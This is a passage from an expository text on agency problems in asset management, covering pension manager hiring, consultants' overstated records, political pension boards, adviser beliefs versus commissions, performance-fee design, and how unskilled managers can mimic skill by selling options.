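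"The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry" (Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) examined 769 pension equity funds from 1983 to 1989. Before fees, the funds trailed the S&P 500 by an average of 1.3% a year, or 2.6% when weighted by assets. Plan officials could question managers in detail about how they chose shares, while most mutual fund investors saw only returns, yet the pension funds did no better than mutual funds and probably somewhat worse.

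The average fund's shortfall could have been bad luck, since seven years is a short record. The results also fit a more innocent explanation, which Lakonishok and colleagues acknowledge, that officials overestimate their ability to spot good managers.

When critics doubted that the delegated asset management industry could survive in its existing form, the economists Hart and Perry replied that its inefficiencies could last indefinitely as a cost of doing business (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz 2024, *Choosing Investment Managers*). Hart and Perry seem to have been right. By the end of 2018, pension funds, endowments, foundations and sovereign wealth funds held about $37 trillion, and outside firms managed most of it.

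In 2015 Nicola Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny offered a more favourable explanation, in which clients pay for a manager they trust because trust makes them less anxious about taking risk. This could benefit pension members if their trustees would otherwise keep too much in cash, but it does little for them if the trustees would have bought shares anyway.

### Hiring winners and firing losers

Trustees who are unhappy with a manager can hire another. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examines such decisions by 3,400 plan sponsors (the employers and institutions behind the plans) between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors hired managers after excellent results, which did not continue. According to CXO Advisory, an early draft reported that newly hired managers of US shares had beaten their benchmarks by 12.0% over the three years before hiring,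 but by only 0.7% over the three years after. Sponsors that replaced a manager would have done about as well by keeping the one they fired.

In Lakonishok and colleagues' data, a pension fund's ranking in one year was a poor guide to its return in the next. Funds in the top quarter one year earned 17.6% on average the following year, while those in the bottom quarter earned 18.5%.

Replacing a manager may still be sensible if key staff have left or the manager has broken the mandate, and sponsors do fire managers for reasons other than returns. But if selling one portfolio and buying another costs 0.5%, moving $100 million costs the plan $500,000. An official worried about blame may accept that cost because a manager with poor recent returns is harder to defend than one with good recent returns. An official who believes that good returns last may accept it too, and it is hard to tell the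 two motives apart from hiring records alone.

Goyal and colleagues examined 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 US sponsors from 2002 to 2017, comparing the managers hired with those the sponsors could have hired instead. An available manager had about a 1% chance of winning a given contract. A personal connection to the sponsor's staff raised that chance by 18%, and a strong connection raised it by 69%. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised it by 29%.

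Sponsors were no better at choosing among managers they knew than among strangers, which suggests that connections did not help them learn which managers were good. Connected managers also did not charge lower fees. Over the three years after hiring, hired managers trailed the available alternatives by a total of 0.93%. Public pension plans accounted for all of this shortfall, while the managers chosen by other sponsors did about as well as the alternatives.

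### What consultants' recommendations are worth

*Picking winners* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) uses thirteen years of surveys covering consultants with about 90% of the consulting market. When a third of consultants began to recommend a US share product, it grew by about $0.8 billion, or 10%, within a year. Recommendations depended more on consultants' impressions of the manager's investment process and service than on past returns.

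Even so, the recommended products did not beat the others. When each product was given equal weight, they earned about 1% a year less. Size seems to explain this gap, since consultants favoured large products, which did worse. The study covers only US shares, where good managers may be especially hard to find. But in 2018 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found no sign that consultants' "Buy" ratings added value after fees in any significant asset class, according to The Evidence-Based Investor.

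UK pension trustees may hire consultants simply because the law requires them to take expert written advice. However, Jones and Martinez found that sponsors followed consultants' recommendations even when their own expectations of managers' performance favoured a different choice. This suggests that sponsors value the advice partly as protection from criticism, because if they valued it only for better forecasts, we would expect them to revise their own forecasts to match.

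Consultants also tell trustees that their recommendations add value. Cookson and colleagues obtained confidential records from the UK regulator for three leading consultants, covering 2006 to 2015. On average, the consultants claimed that their recommended products had earned an extra 1.73% a year, but these products had earned 0.20% less than similar ones that trustees could have bought.

Much of the difference came from the choice of comparison. The consultants measured products against market indices, which institutional products generally beat before fees, so a consultant who chose at random would also have looked skilled. Products that the consultants had stopped recommending beat their indices by just as much. Some consultants also counted returns from before a product entered the database, which managers tend to submit only when those returns are good. Others left out products that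 had been on the recommended list too briefly. One consultant claimed that 88% of its recommendations beat their benchmark over five years, but across the three consultants only about 52% of recommendations beat the median similar product.

Trustees could not correct for the consultants' exaggeration by discounting every claim equally, because the amount varied between consultants. Independent checks were also difficult. In an earlier project, a consultancy gave Jenkinson and Jones its data, then blocked publication when it learned the result, according to the University of Oxford's *'Shining a bright light into a dark corner'*.

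The CMA responded in 2019 with new rules. It was mainly concerned about fiduciary management, in which trustees delegate investment decisions to an outside firm, often the consultant that already advises them. The CMA's *Investment Consultancy and Fiduciary Management Market Investigation Order 2019* required trustees to invite bids from at least three unrelated firms before delegating 20% or more of the plan's assets this way. Trustees who had already appointed a firm without competition had five years to seek bids, and firms had to disclose their fees clearly and report past results in a standard way (CMA announcement of the reforms).

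Trustees must also set objectives for their consultant, and consultants must meet minimum standards when they advertise the record of their recommendations, according to the CMA's *Explanatory note*. The trustees' duties have been part of ordinary pension regulations since October 2022. These rules should make it harder for consultants to exaggerate their record, but they do less to stop trustees from using consultants to protect themselves from blame, since a consultant who reports honestly can still provide that protection.

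### Politicians on the board

Trustees can have loyalties of their own. *Political Representation and Governance* (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, 2018) studied 212 US public pension plans, whose boards include varying numbers of state officials, plan members and outsiders. It compared the plans' returns on 13,559 investments in private equity, venture capital, property and similar funds between 1990 and 2011.

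Pension boards with more politicians earned lower investment returns. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of board members who were officials appointed by other officials was associated with returns 0.91 percentage points a year lower after fees. The same increase in officials who sat on the board because of their office, such as state treasurers, was associated with returns 0.52 points lower. Poor returns are unlikely to have caused the political appointments, because most states had fixed the make-up of their boards decades earlier, before private equity mattered. The result also held when comparing plans in the same state.

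Andonov and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Lack of expertise explained the weaker results of boards with many elected plan members, but not those of boards with many politicians, who had reasonable financial experience.
- Political favouritism explained part of the shortfall. Officials put more money into local funds, which did worse, but their other investments also lagged.
- Campaign money seemed to matter too. For a $10 billion plan, an extra $100,000 in finance-industry donations to board members went with returns 0.24 points lower.

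Donations do not prove bribery, but some officials did take bribes. A court convicted Paul Silvester, a former Connecticut treasurer with an MBA and a professional investment qualification, of taking bribes to steer pension money. One fund involved received $27.5 million from the state and returned about 8% of it.

According to Kiger's *How Politicians Hurt Your Public Pension Plan* (2019), politicians were better at choosing trustees than investments. They tended to appoint outsiders with financial expertise to the board seats reserved for the public, and these outsiders made the best decisions.

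### When each manager sees only one part

A plan can lose money even if every manager is loyal and skilled. *Optimal Decentralized Investment Management* (van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen, 2008) analyses a chief investment officer who divides a portfolio among specialists. Each specialist chooses the best portfolio within one type of asset and ignores how it combines with the other specialists' portfolios.

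Suppose a plan gives half its money to a manager of shares and half to a manager of corporate bonds. Each expects to beat the benchmark by 1.0% with banks or by 0.9% with another industry, at a tracking error of 4% either way. Both choose banks. The plan's tracking error depends on ρ, the correlation between the two managers' results:

plan's tracking error = 4% × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Bank shares and bank bonds tend to do badly together, so let ρ be 0.9, which gives the plan a tracking error of 3.9%. If one manager had chosen an unrelated industry, ρ would be zero and the tracking error 2.8%. The plan would have given up only 0.05 points of expected return to remove more than a quarter of its active risk, but neither manager could see that trade-off.

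Managers' bets can also cancel out. When one manager sells a share that another buys, the plan pays for both trades but its overall holding doesn't change. Lakonishok and colleagues noted that sponsors who hire a manager of every style, so that nobody can accuse them of missing one, may end up paying active management fees for a portfolio close to the index.

A pension plan's chief investment officer cannot observe how much risk each manager is willing to take, and managers often plan over a shorter period than the plan does. Van Binsbergen and colleagues find that the resulting losses can be large, but that benchmarks designed with the whole portfolio in mind recover much of them.

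Sponsors may have good reason to accept some of this loss. In *Decentralized Investment Management*, Blake, Timmermann and colleagues document how pension funds moved from one general manager to several competing specialists. They find that the specialists performed better, and that sponsors partly made up for the lack of coordination by giving each manager less room for risk.

### Whether the layers earn their cost

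A member could not do most of this work alone, or negotiate the low fees that large plans pay. Consultants' charges fall from about 0.09% for plans with less than $70 million to 0.02% for those with $1 billion. Alexander Dyck and Lukasz Pomorski found in 2011 that the largest plans earned nearly half a percentage point a year more than small ones. But much of that advantage came from managing money in-house, so scale helped partly by letting plans remove a layer of delegation.

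Specialist checks can prevent disasters. The consultancy Aksia warned its clients away from Bernard Madoff's fraud after finding that a tiny, obscure accounting firm audited his multibillion-dollar business. Fairfield Greenwich, an intermediary that took a share of profits for selecting and monitoring managers, put billions of its clients' dollars into the same fraud. An extra layer of delegation is therefore worth paying for only if the intermediary carries out such checks.

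The best evidence in favour of institutional managers comes from *Asset managers* (Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse, 2019), which found that their accounts beat their benchmarks after fees between 2000 and 2012. The gain came from favouring types of shares and bonds that did well. A plan might have copied this approach cheaply, but mixes of the index and institutional funds available at the time would not have produced a better return for the risk.

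Results for whole plans since the 2008 crisis are less favourable. Richard Ennis, a former pension consultant, estimated in 2020 that US public plans had trailed index mixes of similar risk by 1.0% a year over the decade to mid-2018, and that endowments had trailed by 1.6%. In 2025 he wrote that elite endowments with large holdings of private assets still trailed simple index strategies. The comparison depends on the starting date. Jean-Pierre Aubry and Yimeng Yin of Boston College found in 2024 that public plans had roughly matched a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds since 2000, because they beat it before the crisis and trailed it afterwards. Any comparison based on reported risk may still favour the plans, because smoothed valuations make private assets look less risky than they are.

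For the hypothetical $1 billion plan, a 1% shortfall would be $10 million a year, fifty times the consultant's fee. Trustees often miss such a shortfall because they compare each manager with a separate benchmark. The consultant or staff who chose the managers often help choose those benchmarks. In November 2025 the board of CalPERS, the largest US public pension plan, voted to replace its separate targets for each type of asset with a single reference portfolio of 75% shares and 25% bonds. From July 2026, staff may depart from that mix within a risk limit, and the board can compare the fund's return with what two index funds would have earned.

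## Self-interest, mistaken beliefs or flawed evaluation

Suppose an adviser keeps recommending expensive funds that trail the index. She may know they are poor and want the commission, or she may believe they will beat the index. Or her employer may rank advisers by last year's returns on the funds they chose, so she has learned to pick recent winners and considers this good work. The client loses the same amount in each case, but a ban on commissions would change the advice only if the commission was the reason for it.

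Flawed evaluation overlaps with self-interest, because people who chase a bonus or protect a job are acting in their own interest. But with flawed evaluation, the client or employer chose the measure to reflect good work, and an agent can score well on it without knowingly cheating anyone. A bad measure can also do harm when no agent changes their behavior because of it. Clients who always hire the managers with the best recent returns will hire many who take large risks, even if those managers have always invested that way.

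The three causes predict different behaviour.

| Cause | With the agent's own money | When pay changes | When the measure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Avoids what clients are sold | Advice follows the pay | Little effect, unless pay or the risk of detection also changes |
| Mistaken belief | Buys the same things | Little effect | Little effect |
| Flawed evaluation | Stops, because nobody is keeping score | Little effect, unless pay depends on the measure | Behaviour shifts to suit the new measure |

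### Advisers who buy what they sell

Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared how US estate agents sold their own homes and their clients' homes. The agents' own homes stayed on the market longer and sold at higher prices, which suggests that agents hurry their clients into selling.

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, made the same comparison for Canadian financial advisers and found the opposite. Two firms supplied records from 1999 to 2013 on more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients. The advisers earned commissions on other companies' mutual funds and had no fiduciary duty. Most kept their own savings at their firm, in accounts visible to the researchers but not to clients. The fees and returns in the table come from the published paper, and the other figures come from a 2017 draft.

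| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assets in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average past-year rank of funds bought (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Average expense ratio | 2.35% | 2.44% |
| Net alpha | about −3% a year | about −3% a year |

A 3% shortfall on savings of $125,000 is $3,750 a year. The advisers' returns include commissions on their own purchases, which added about 0.7 percentage points a year. These commissions made expensive funds less costly for them than for clients, but an adviser who knew better would still have chosen an index fund.

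An adviser might buy poor funds just to persuade clients to do the same. Linnainmaa and colleagues tested this by following more than 400 advisers who stopped advising. Nearly 90% kept a portfolio at their old firm, and they continued to buy active funds about as expensive for their type as before. Advisers with more of their own money at stake, relative to their clients', invested more like their clients. The average adviser would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying the clients' portfolios exactly, so the funds that advisers bought only for themselves were, if anything, worse.

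The similarity could also arise because investors choose advisers who think as they do. To test this, the researchers looked at clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. Before these clients changed advisers, about 1% of their purchases coincided with those of their future adviser, and afterwards the figure more than quadrupled.

This is strong evidence that many advisers believed in what they recommended, but it comes from only two firms, and advisers elsewhere may behave differently. The paper discloses that financial institutions gave C$55,000 to support one of the researchers' work.

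Advisers seem to apply their own investment preferences to nearly all their clients. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) found that Canadian clients' age, income, risk tolerance and other traits explained only 13% of the variation in how much of their portfolios they held in shares. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%, and the best predictor of a client's portfolio was the adviser's own. Clients who worked in finance held slightly more in shares than others, although they could lose their jobs as well as their savings in a market crash.

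Giving everyone the same portfolio saves work, so self-interest could also explain the practice. The advice had some value. Foerster and colleagues estimate that advisers raised the share of risky assets in clients' portfolios by 30 percentage points. If shares earn 6% a year more than cash, this adds 1.8 percentage points to the expected annual return. But the clients paid about 1.7% a year more than a ready-made retirement fund would have charged.

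### Trades that helped only the adviser

*Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier draft by the same researchers (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), found clearer signs of self-interest. About 64% of the average client's money was in funds with a deferred sales charge. The fund company typically pays the adviser 5% when the client buys such a fund, then 0.5% a year. A client who sells within seven years pays a penalty, which shrinks each year.

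Once the penalty expires, the adviser can earn more by moving the client to another fund. A fund of the same kind would pay another 5%, while one with a front load would typically pay 1% a year instead of 0.5%, or $100 instead of $50 on $10,000.

In most months, clients sold between 1% and 2% of the funds they still held, but sales jumped in the month the penalty ended. Clients might have been waiting to sell without a charge, but they would not have bought so many similar funds if they had needed cash or wanted a different mix of investments.

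| | When the penalty expired | In other months |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers who bought another fund | 88.5% | 70.9% |
| Of those, share who bought the same type of fund | 87.6% | 37.5% |

Most of these clients moved to funds with front loads, though advisers often waived the loads. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that the advisers' extra pay must ultimately come from clients. The direct harm was probably modest, because it came mainly from tax on gains outside retirement accounts and, for a minority of clients, another seven years of penalties.

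When an adviser and a client bought the same fund, they chose the same sales-charge version only 45% of the time. Advisers may therefore have believed the funds they recommended were good, but acted in their own interest when deciding which version to sell and when to replace it.

In the draft, differences in advisers' pay explained 0.4% of the variation in how much clients chased past returns, and adding the advisers' own habits raised this to 11.2%. This suggests that advisers' beliefs matter more than differences in their pay, but it can't show how much commissions matter overall. If the same commissions pushed every adviser towards expensive funds, all their clients would pay too much, but differences in pay between advisers wouldn't explain any of the excess.

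### How a commission can become a belief

People who think most savers need only a few index funds are unlikely to become commission-paid advisers, and firms can reinforce this by hiring people who believe in active management. Each adviser is then sincere, but the firm's interest in commissions still determines what clients hear. Linnainmaa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that removing the conflict of interest could still lower costs slowly, as firms hired different people.

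Firms might also teach new advisers to believe in expensive funds. But some of the Canadian advisers had been clients before they joined the industry, and they invested in much the same way then. The funds they bought ranked 67th out of 100 on past returns when they were clients and 64th once they were advising, and their other habits changed little. This is evidence against training as the main cause. It does not rule out an earlier influence, because some had been clients of the firm they later joined, and an adviser there may have chosen their funds.

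Pay can also change what people believe. Chen and Gesche, in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, offered some participants a one-time bonus for recommending a risky lottery that suited only people who enjoy risk. Those participants then chose a lottery for themselves and advised another client without a bonus. They chose and recommended the risky lottery up to six times as often as participants who had never been offered the bonus.

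Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Bribing the Self* that self-deception lets advisers give biased advice and still think of themselves as ethical. They asked more than 2,000 people to recommend one of two investments and varied when the participants learned which one paid a commission, according to Institutional Investor's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*.

These experiments weaken the argument based on how advisers invest their own money. The Canadian advisers who left the industry had earned commissions for years, so their later purchases may reflect beliefs that the commissions helped form. The investments they made before becoming advisers are better evidence, and suggest that people who already held these beliefs were more likely to become advisers.

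Making advisers liable for bad advice may not help much if the conflict of interest lies with the firm. In the model in *When Liability is Not Enough* (Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022), firms respond to greater liability by paying advisers larger bonuses, and the advice stays as biased as before.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

A pay scheme can go wrong without greed or false beliefs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an agent who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks makes the agent work harder at them but give less attention to the rest. For instance, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may neglect the pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

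Suppose an adviser has two tasks, finding out what clients need and choosing funds. Choosing funds is useless without knowing the client, so let the weekly value of her work be

value = $10 × hours on clients' needs × hours on funds

On a fixed salary she is content to work 40 hours and divides them as her employer asks. Each hour beyond 40 is more tiring than the last, so she would want $2 for the first, $4 for the second and so on. With a bonus of $20 an hour, she works 50 hours.

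| Pay | Hours on clients' needs | Hours on funds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | $4,000 |
| Salary and a bonus for work on funds | 0 | 50 | $0 |
| Salary and equal bonuses for both tasks | 25 | 25 | $6,250 |

The bonus for funds alone makes her work longer hours but produces nothing of value. Equal bonuses would be best, but the employer can pay them only if it can measure how well she understands her clients. Otherwise, the fixed salary is better. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for any case in which the unmeasured task is essential and the agent finds the two tasks equally tiring, even if the agent doesn't mind risk.

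Real jobs are less extreme than the model, because an adviser who ignored her clients completely would lose them, and many people take pride in work that nobody measures. The model also assumes that people on a fixed salary do a reasonable amount of work. But its main prediction fits some ordinary businesses. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profits, while franchisees pay the chain at most 10% of sales and keep the rest. A franchisee also owns the future value of the restaurant, which gives her a reason not to neglect that value for this month's takings.

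A fund manager's return this year is easier to measure than the chance of a large loss in five years, so a bonus based on the yearly return could lead an honest manager to spend too little time on distant risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest restricting what the agent may do when good measures are lacking, or giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A hedge fund can divide tasks this way by having someone other than the manager value its assets.

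### Which cause fits which failure

The evidence for self-interest is strongest when an agent's choice makes no sense as investment advice. For example, no belief about markets could lead a broker to recommend a dominated bond over the better version of it. The best evidence for mistaken beliefs is that the Canadian advisers lost money themselves. The most persuasive evidence for flawed evaluation is that fund managers' risk-taking depended on which benchmark their bonuses were tied to.

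| Failure | Best-supported cause | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late trading and secret market-timing deals | Self-interest | Companies negotiated payment for access |
| Dominated bonds and churning | Self-interest | The broker gains and the client gets nothing in return |
| Undisclosed private equity charges | Self-interest | Firms controlled both sides of the contract |
| Portfolio pumping | Self-interest | It faded once regulators and the press took notice |
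| Risk-taking near a bonus threshold | Flawed evaluation | It follows the benchmark in the contract |
| Closet indexing | Mixed: flawed evaluation and self-interest | Career concerns keep managers near the index, but the fee stays high |
| Green window dressing | Mixed: flawed evaluation and self-interest | Trades follow the rating calendar, and managers reverse them |
| Expensive active funds sold by advisers | Mixed: mistaken belief and self-interest | Advisers buy them too, but sales also follow commissions |
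| Smoothed valuations | Mixed: self-interest and flawed evaluation, besides honest delay | Managers fear withdrawals, and some clients prefer smooth returns |
| Hiring managers after good returns | Mixed: mistaken belief and flawed evaluation | Officials may trust past returns or want a choice they can defend |

These judgements concern the typical case. A manager who inflates a share price also exploits a flawed measure, the closing price, but does so knowingly, so self-interest is the better description.

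The mix of causes matters most for financial advice, because governments have to decide whether to ban commissions. The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicts of interest would raise returns on retirement savings by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain, because advisers who believe in active funds would still recommend them. But changing incentives can work quickly. Sales of expensive US annuities fell after the 2015 fiduciary proposal, too soon for advisers' beliefs about investing to have changed much.

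Correcting beliefs is harder, since a regulator that trains or licenses advisers has to decide what good advice is, and may limit choice or raise the cost of entering the profession. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggested in 2015 that clients should instead see their fees and how their returns compare with a passive alternative. This would help whether or not the adviser was sincere, if clients read the disclosure. Clients often haven't read fee disclosures, but a single figure such as "$3,750 less than an index fund last year" might be harder to overlook than a percentage in a prospectus.

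## Pay contracts designed to align managers with clients

Clients can try to align a manager's interests with their own through a contract that lowers the fee after poor results, requires the manager to invest in the fund, or holds back the bonus for several years. Such terms weaken some of the manager's incentives to act against clients, but they do not give clients a reliable way to tell skilled managers from unskilled ones.

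### Fees that fall as well as rise

According to an SEC notice, Congress restricted performance fees in 1940 because they were "heads I win, tails you lose" arrangements. Since 1970, US law has allowed mutual funds to charge a fulcrum fee, which rises and falls in proportion to the fund's performance against a suitable index (Federal Register, 2026). According to ICI, a mutual fund can charge another kind of performance fee only if all its shareholders are "qualified clients", a category meant mainly for the wealthy.

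Suppose a $1 billion fund charges 1% plus or minus a tenth of the gap between its return and the index, up to a gap of 4 points. The fee then ranges from $6 million to $14 million. An even chance of finishing 4 points ahead or behind leaves the expected fee at $10 million, so the manager gains nothing on average from the gamble, whereas she would gain under convex pay. But the limit gives a manager who is already 4 points behind some incentive to gamble, because falling further wouldn't reduce her fee and catching up with the index would raise it by $4 million.

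Elton, Gruber and Blake compared funds that charged fulcrum fees in the 1990s with similar funds that did not, in *Incentive Fees and Mutual Funds* (2002 draft, published 2003). The funds with fulcrum fees earned an alpha about 1 percentage point a year higher. Lower expenses accounted for a little under half of the difference, and better choice of investments for the rest. Skilled managers may have adopted the fees to advertise their ability, so the comparison does not show that the fees made managers work harder.

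Despite their better alpha, the funds earned no extra fee on average. They moved only about 0.95% for every 1% move in their benchmark, and in a rising market this reduced their returns by almost exactly as much as their stock picking had added.

Funds with fulcrum fees also took more risk relative to their benchmarks. Elton and colleagues studied stock funds whose fees depended on three years of results. Among the fifth that performed worst over the first two years, the variance of the gap between fund and benchmark returns rose by 58% in the third year, compared with 24% among the fifth that performed best. The difference between these two increases was about a third as large in funds without fulcrum fees.

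Management companies can also weaken a fulcrum fee by choosing an easy benchmark. A quarter of the funds with in-house managers used the average of other mutual funds, which is easier to beat than an index because it is net of expenses. None of the funds with outside managers did so. Eighteen funds dropped the fee during the decade, all after it had reduced their managers' pay. Nine of these soon merged or closed, and the other nine raised their average expense ratio by 0.16 percentage points.

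In 1999, only 108 of 6,716 US stock and bond funds charged fulcrum fees, but those funds held about a tenth of the assets. Fulcrum fees are still unusual, though Fidelity and Vanguard have long used them in many of their active funds. *Carrot and Stick* describes renewed interest in 2017, when Fidelity's Abigail Johnson called for their wider use. A company that charges a flat fee collects it even after bad years, and most savers do not react to fees strongly enough to make it switch.

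### Why a larger share of the gains may not buy more effort

Neal Stoughton showed in 1993, and Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer in 1997, that a manager who receives a larger share of the gains and losses may take smaller positions rather than do more research.

Suppose her research finds an investment with an expected return e above cash and a volatility σ. She puts x dollars of the fund into it and receives a share a of the gain or loss. If γ measures how much she dislikes risk, she chooses x to maximise

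a·x·e − ½·γ·(a·x·σ)²

The first term is her average pay from the investment and the second is the cost to her of its uncertainty. The best choice is

x = e / (a·γ·σ²)

Her average pay is then a·x·e = e² / (γ·σ²), which does not depend on a. The table assumes that e is 5%, σ is 20% and 1/γ is $400,000.

| Manager's share | Amount invested | Her average pay | Typical swing in her pay | Client's average gain |
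|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 million | $25,000 | $100,000 | $2.475 million |
| 2% | $25 million | $25,000 | $100,000 | $1.225 million |

If a manager's share of the fund's returns doubles, she halves the fund's risky position, which leaves her own exposure unchanged. Research is worth no more to her than before, so she has no reason to do more of it. The smaller position also halves the client's gain. Paying her on the gap between the fund's return and a benchmark's does not help, because she can add the benchmark to the portfolio and cancel out the change.

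This result holds only if she can scale the portfolio freely. Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2010) find in *Portfolio Performance and Agency* that trading restrictions are essential because they stop the manager from undoing the contract. If the mandate in the example required her to invest $50 million whenever she found such an opportunity, a 2% share would double her average pay from finding one. It would also double her risk, so the client might have to pay her more to accept the job. The model also leaves out fund flows and the fear of dismissal, either of which can make a manager work hard on a flat fee.

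### Managers who invest in their own funds

A manager with her own savings in the fund shares its expenses and losses. Ajay Khorana, Henri Servaes and Lei Wedge reported in 2007 that almost half of US mutual fund managers had money in their own funds, mostly in modest amounts. Each extra 0.01% of the fund that a manager owned, or $100,000 in a $1 billion fund, was associated with an alpha about 0.03 percentage points higher.

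A manager's $100,000 investment is unlikely to cause a $300,000-a-year gain for the fund's other investors. Managers know more about their funds than outsiders do, and probably invest in the ones they expect to do well. If so, a manager's ownership is useful information for savers, but requiring every manager to invest would not produce the same returns.

Linlin Ma and Yuehua Tang found in 2019 that funds whose managers owned larger stakes in them took less risk, especially where the managers had strong incentives to gamble. But a small stake may do little to offset the incentive from a large bonus. Doubling the volatility of a $1 billion hedge fund can add about $4 million to the manager's expected bonus. If she has $1 million in the fund, the extra volatility makes the value of her investment less certain but doesn't lower it on average. A stake large enough to outweigh the bonus could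 make her too cautious, since her job already depends on the same fund.

### Paying later and taking money back

Longer evaluation periods are useful mainly because they remove the yearly deadline, so a manager who is behind in September has less reason to gamble before December. They also reduce the influence of luck, but three years of returns are still far too few to reveal skill.

The evidence that measuring performance over longer periods improves returns is weak. *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance* (Ma, Tang and Gómez, 2016) reported that managers with performance-based pay did better afterwards, particularly when their pay depended on performance over a longer period. The version published in 2019 found little difference in later performance between the pay arrangements.

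A company can also hold back part of a bonus, or reclaim it later through a clawback. EU rules require many fund companies to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks, generally for at least three years. Clawbacks are common in private equity funds that pay carried interest as they sell each company. Suppose a firm makes a $100 million profit on its first sale and takes 20%, or $20 million, then loses $60 million on the rest. Total profit is $40 million and the firm's 20% share should be $8 million, so it has to return $12 million. By then its partners may have spent the money or left, and many contracts limit repayment to what they kept after tax.

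Both methods work against a manager whose losses appear before the final payment. They do much less against one whose losses are rare.

### How an unskilled manager can imitate a skilled one

Foster and Young (2010) proved in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on returns alone. An earlier draft, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), gives the example of an unskilled manager who runs $100 million of clients' money when one-year government bills yield 4%.

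1. The manager sells options that each pay the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens during the year, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500. A fair price is $100,000 each.
2. Selling 111 of them brings in about $11.1 million. The manager puts this and the clients' money into government bills, which is just enough to cover the payout without borrowing.
3. In nine years out of ten, the event does not happen and the fund grows to about $115.5 million. After a 2% management fee and a fifth of the return above 4%, clients earn 11.2%.
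4. In the tenth year, the buyers collect everything except the interest, which is about $4.4 million.

Before fees, the fund earns on average about what the bills alone would have paid. But the chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the manager can expect more than $19 million in fees over that time. If the fund survives, its record looks better than almost any honest one because it shows the same high return every year. On any test that divides average return by volatility, that record would appear to be overwhelming evidence of skill.

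Suppose 10 skilled managers and 90 imitators start together. After five years, about 53 imitators will still have perfect records. A client who chooses at random from the 63 managers with perfect records will pick an imitator more than 80% of the time. Imitators who claim smaller excess returns last longer, and one who claims to beat Treasury bills by 3% a year has a 74% chance of surviving for ten years.

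Deferring pay does not stop managers from collecting fees on faked returns. Suppose a manager receives nothing for ten years and then 20% of the gain above what Treasury bills would have earned. If bills double in value over the decade, an imitator who starts with $100 million and fakes returns 3% a year above bills has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million. A clawback takes nothing from an imitator whose fund survives until the clawback expires. Requiring the manager to own part of the fund does not help much either, because an imitator loses nothing on average on fairly priced options and can hedge the stake privately.

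The remaining possibility is a penalty for failure. To make sure of collecting it, the client could require a deposit of $10 million, held in bills for five years and forfeited if the fund collapses. Now compare the smallest fee that would attract each type of manager:

- A skilled manager who beats the bills by 11% every year could have earned an extra 69% by investing the $10 million herself. She will accept only if the fee is worth more than $6.9 million.
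- An imitator has a 59% chance of earning the fee and a 41% chance of losing the deposit. This is worthwhile on average if 0.59 × fee is more than 0.41 × $10 million, which again means a fee above $6.9 million.

A larger deposit raises both thresholds equally. Any penalty that keeps out the imitator therefore also keeps out the skilled manager.

The exact match assumes that the imitator cares only about average pay, can sell options at a fair price and does not fear prison or disgrace. It also assumes that the skilled manager could earn the same high return on her own money. In reality, a 41% chance of losing $10 million would frighten many people even if the gamble were worth taking on average, so large deposits probably deter some imitators. But they would also deter skilled managers who are not rich, and even skilled managers have bad years that might trigger the penalty.

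*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about long-term contracts. It considers managers who have some skill but may hide the risk of a rare disaster to look better, and proposes adjusting payment dates based on their cumulative results. This could improve the behaviour of managers worth employing, but it doesn't contradict Foster and Young's result about managers with no skill.

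### What clients can learn from holdings

The imitation works only if clients see nothing but returns. Anyone who looked at the fund's positions would see that it had sold 111 options and held government bills. Foster and Young conclude that deferred bonuses and clawbacks will not prevent gaming unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies.

An occasional list of holdings may not reveal the strategy. Andrew Lo has described a more ordinary version, in which the manager sells options that pay out if the S&P 500 falls by more than about 7% within one to three months. Many such options expire before the next quarterly report. Managers also reasonably object to publishing every trade, since rivals could copy them. An independent custodian or risk firm can check for sold options without making the manager's positions public.

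Clients can also limit what a fund may hold, but the limit has to cover rare losses. Suppose the mandate caps the amount a fund could lose in a month, excluding the worst 1% of outcomes. A collapse with a 10% yearly chance, spread evenly over the year, has about a 0.9% chance of happening in any month, so this cap would not cover it. A cap on the total payout on options the fund has sold, or on its loss in a specified market crash, would cover it. Foster and Young warn that it is very hard to design risk measures that a manager cannot get around with other derivatives.

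These checks probably matter most for hedge funds. A US mutual fund could not easily run the strategy in its pure form, because it faces limits on borrowing and derivatives and has to publish its holdings. It could still take similar risks by buying bonds that pay extra interest and occasionally default.

### A performance measure that resists gaming

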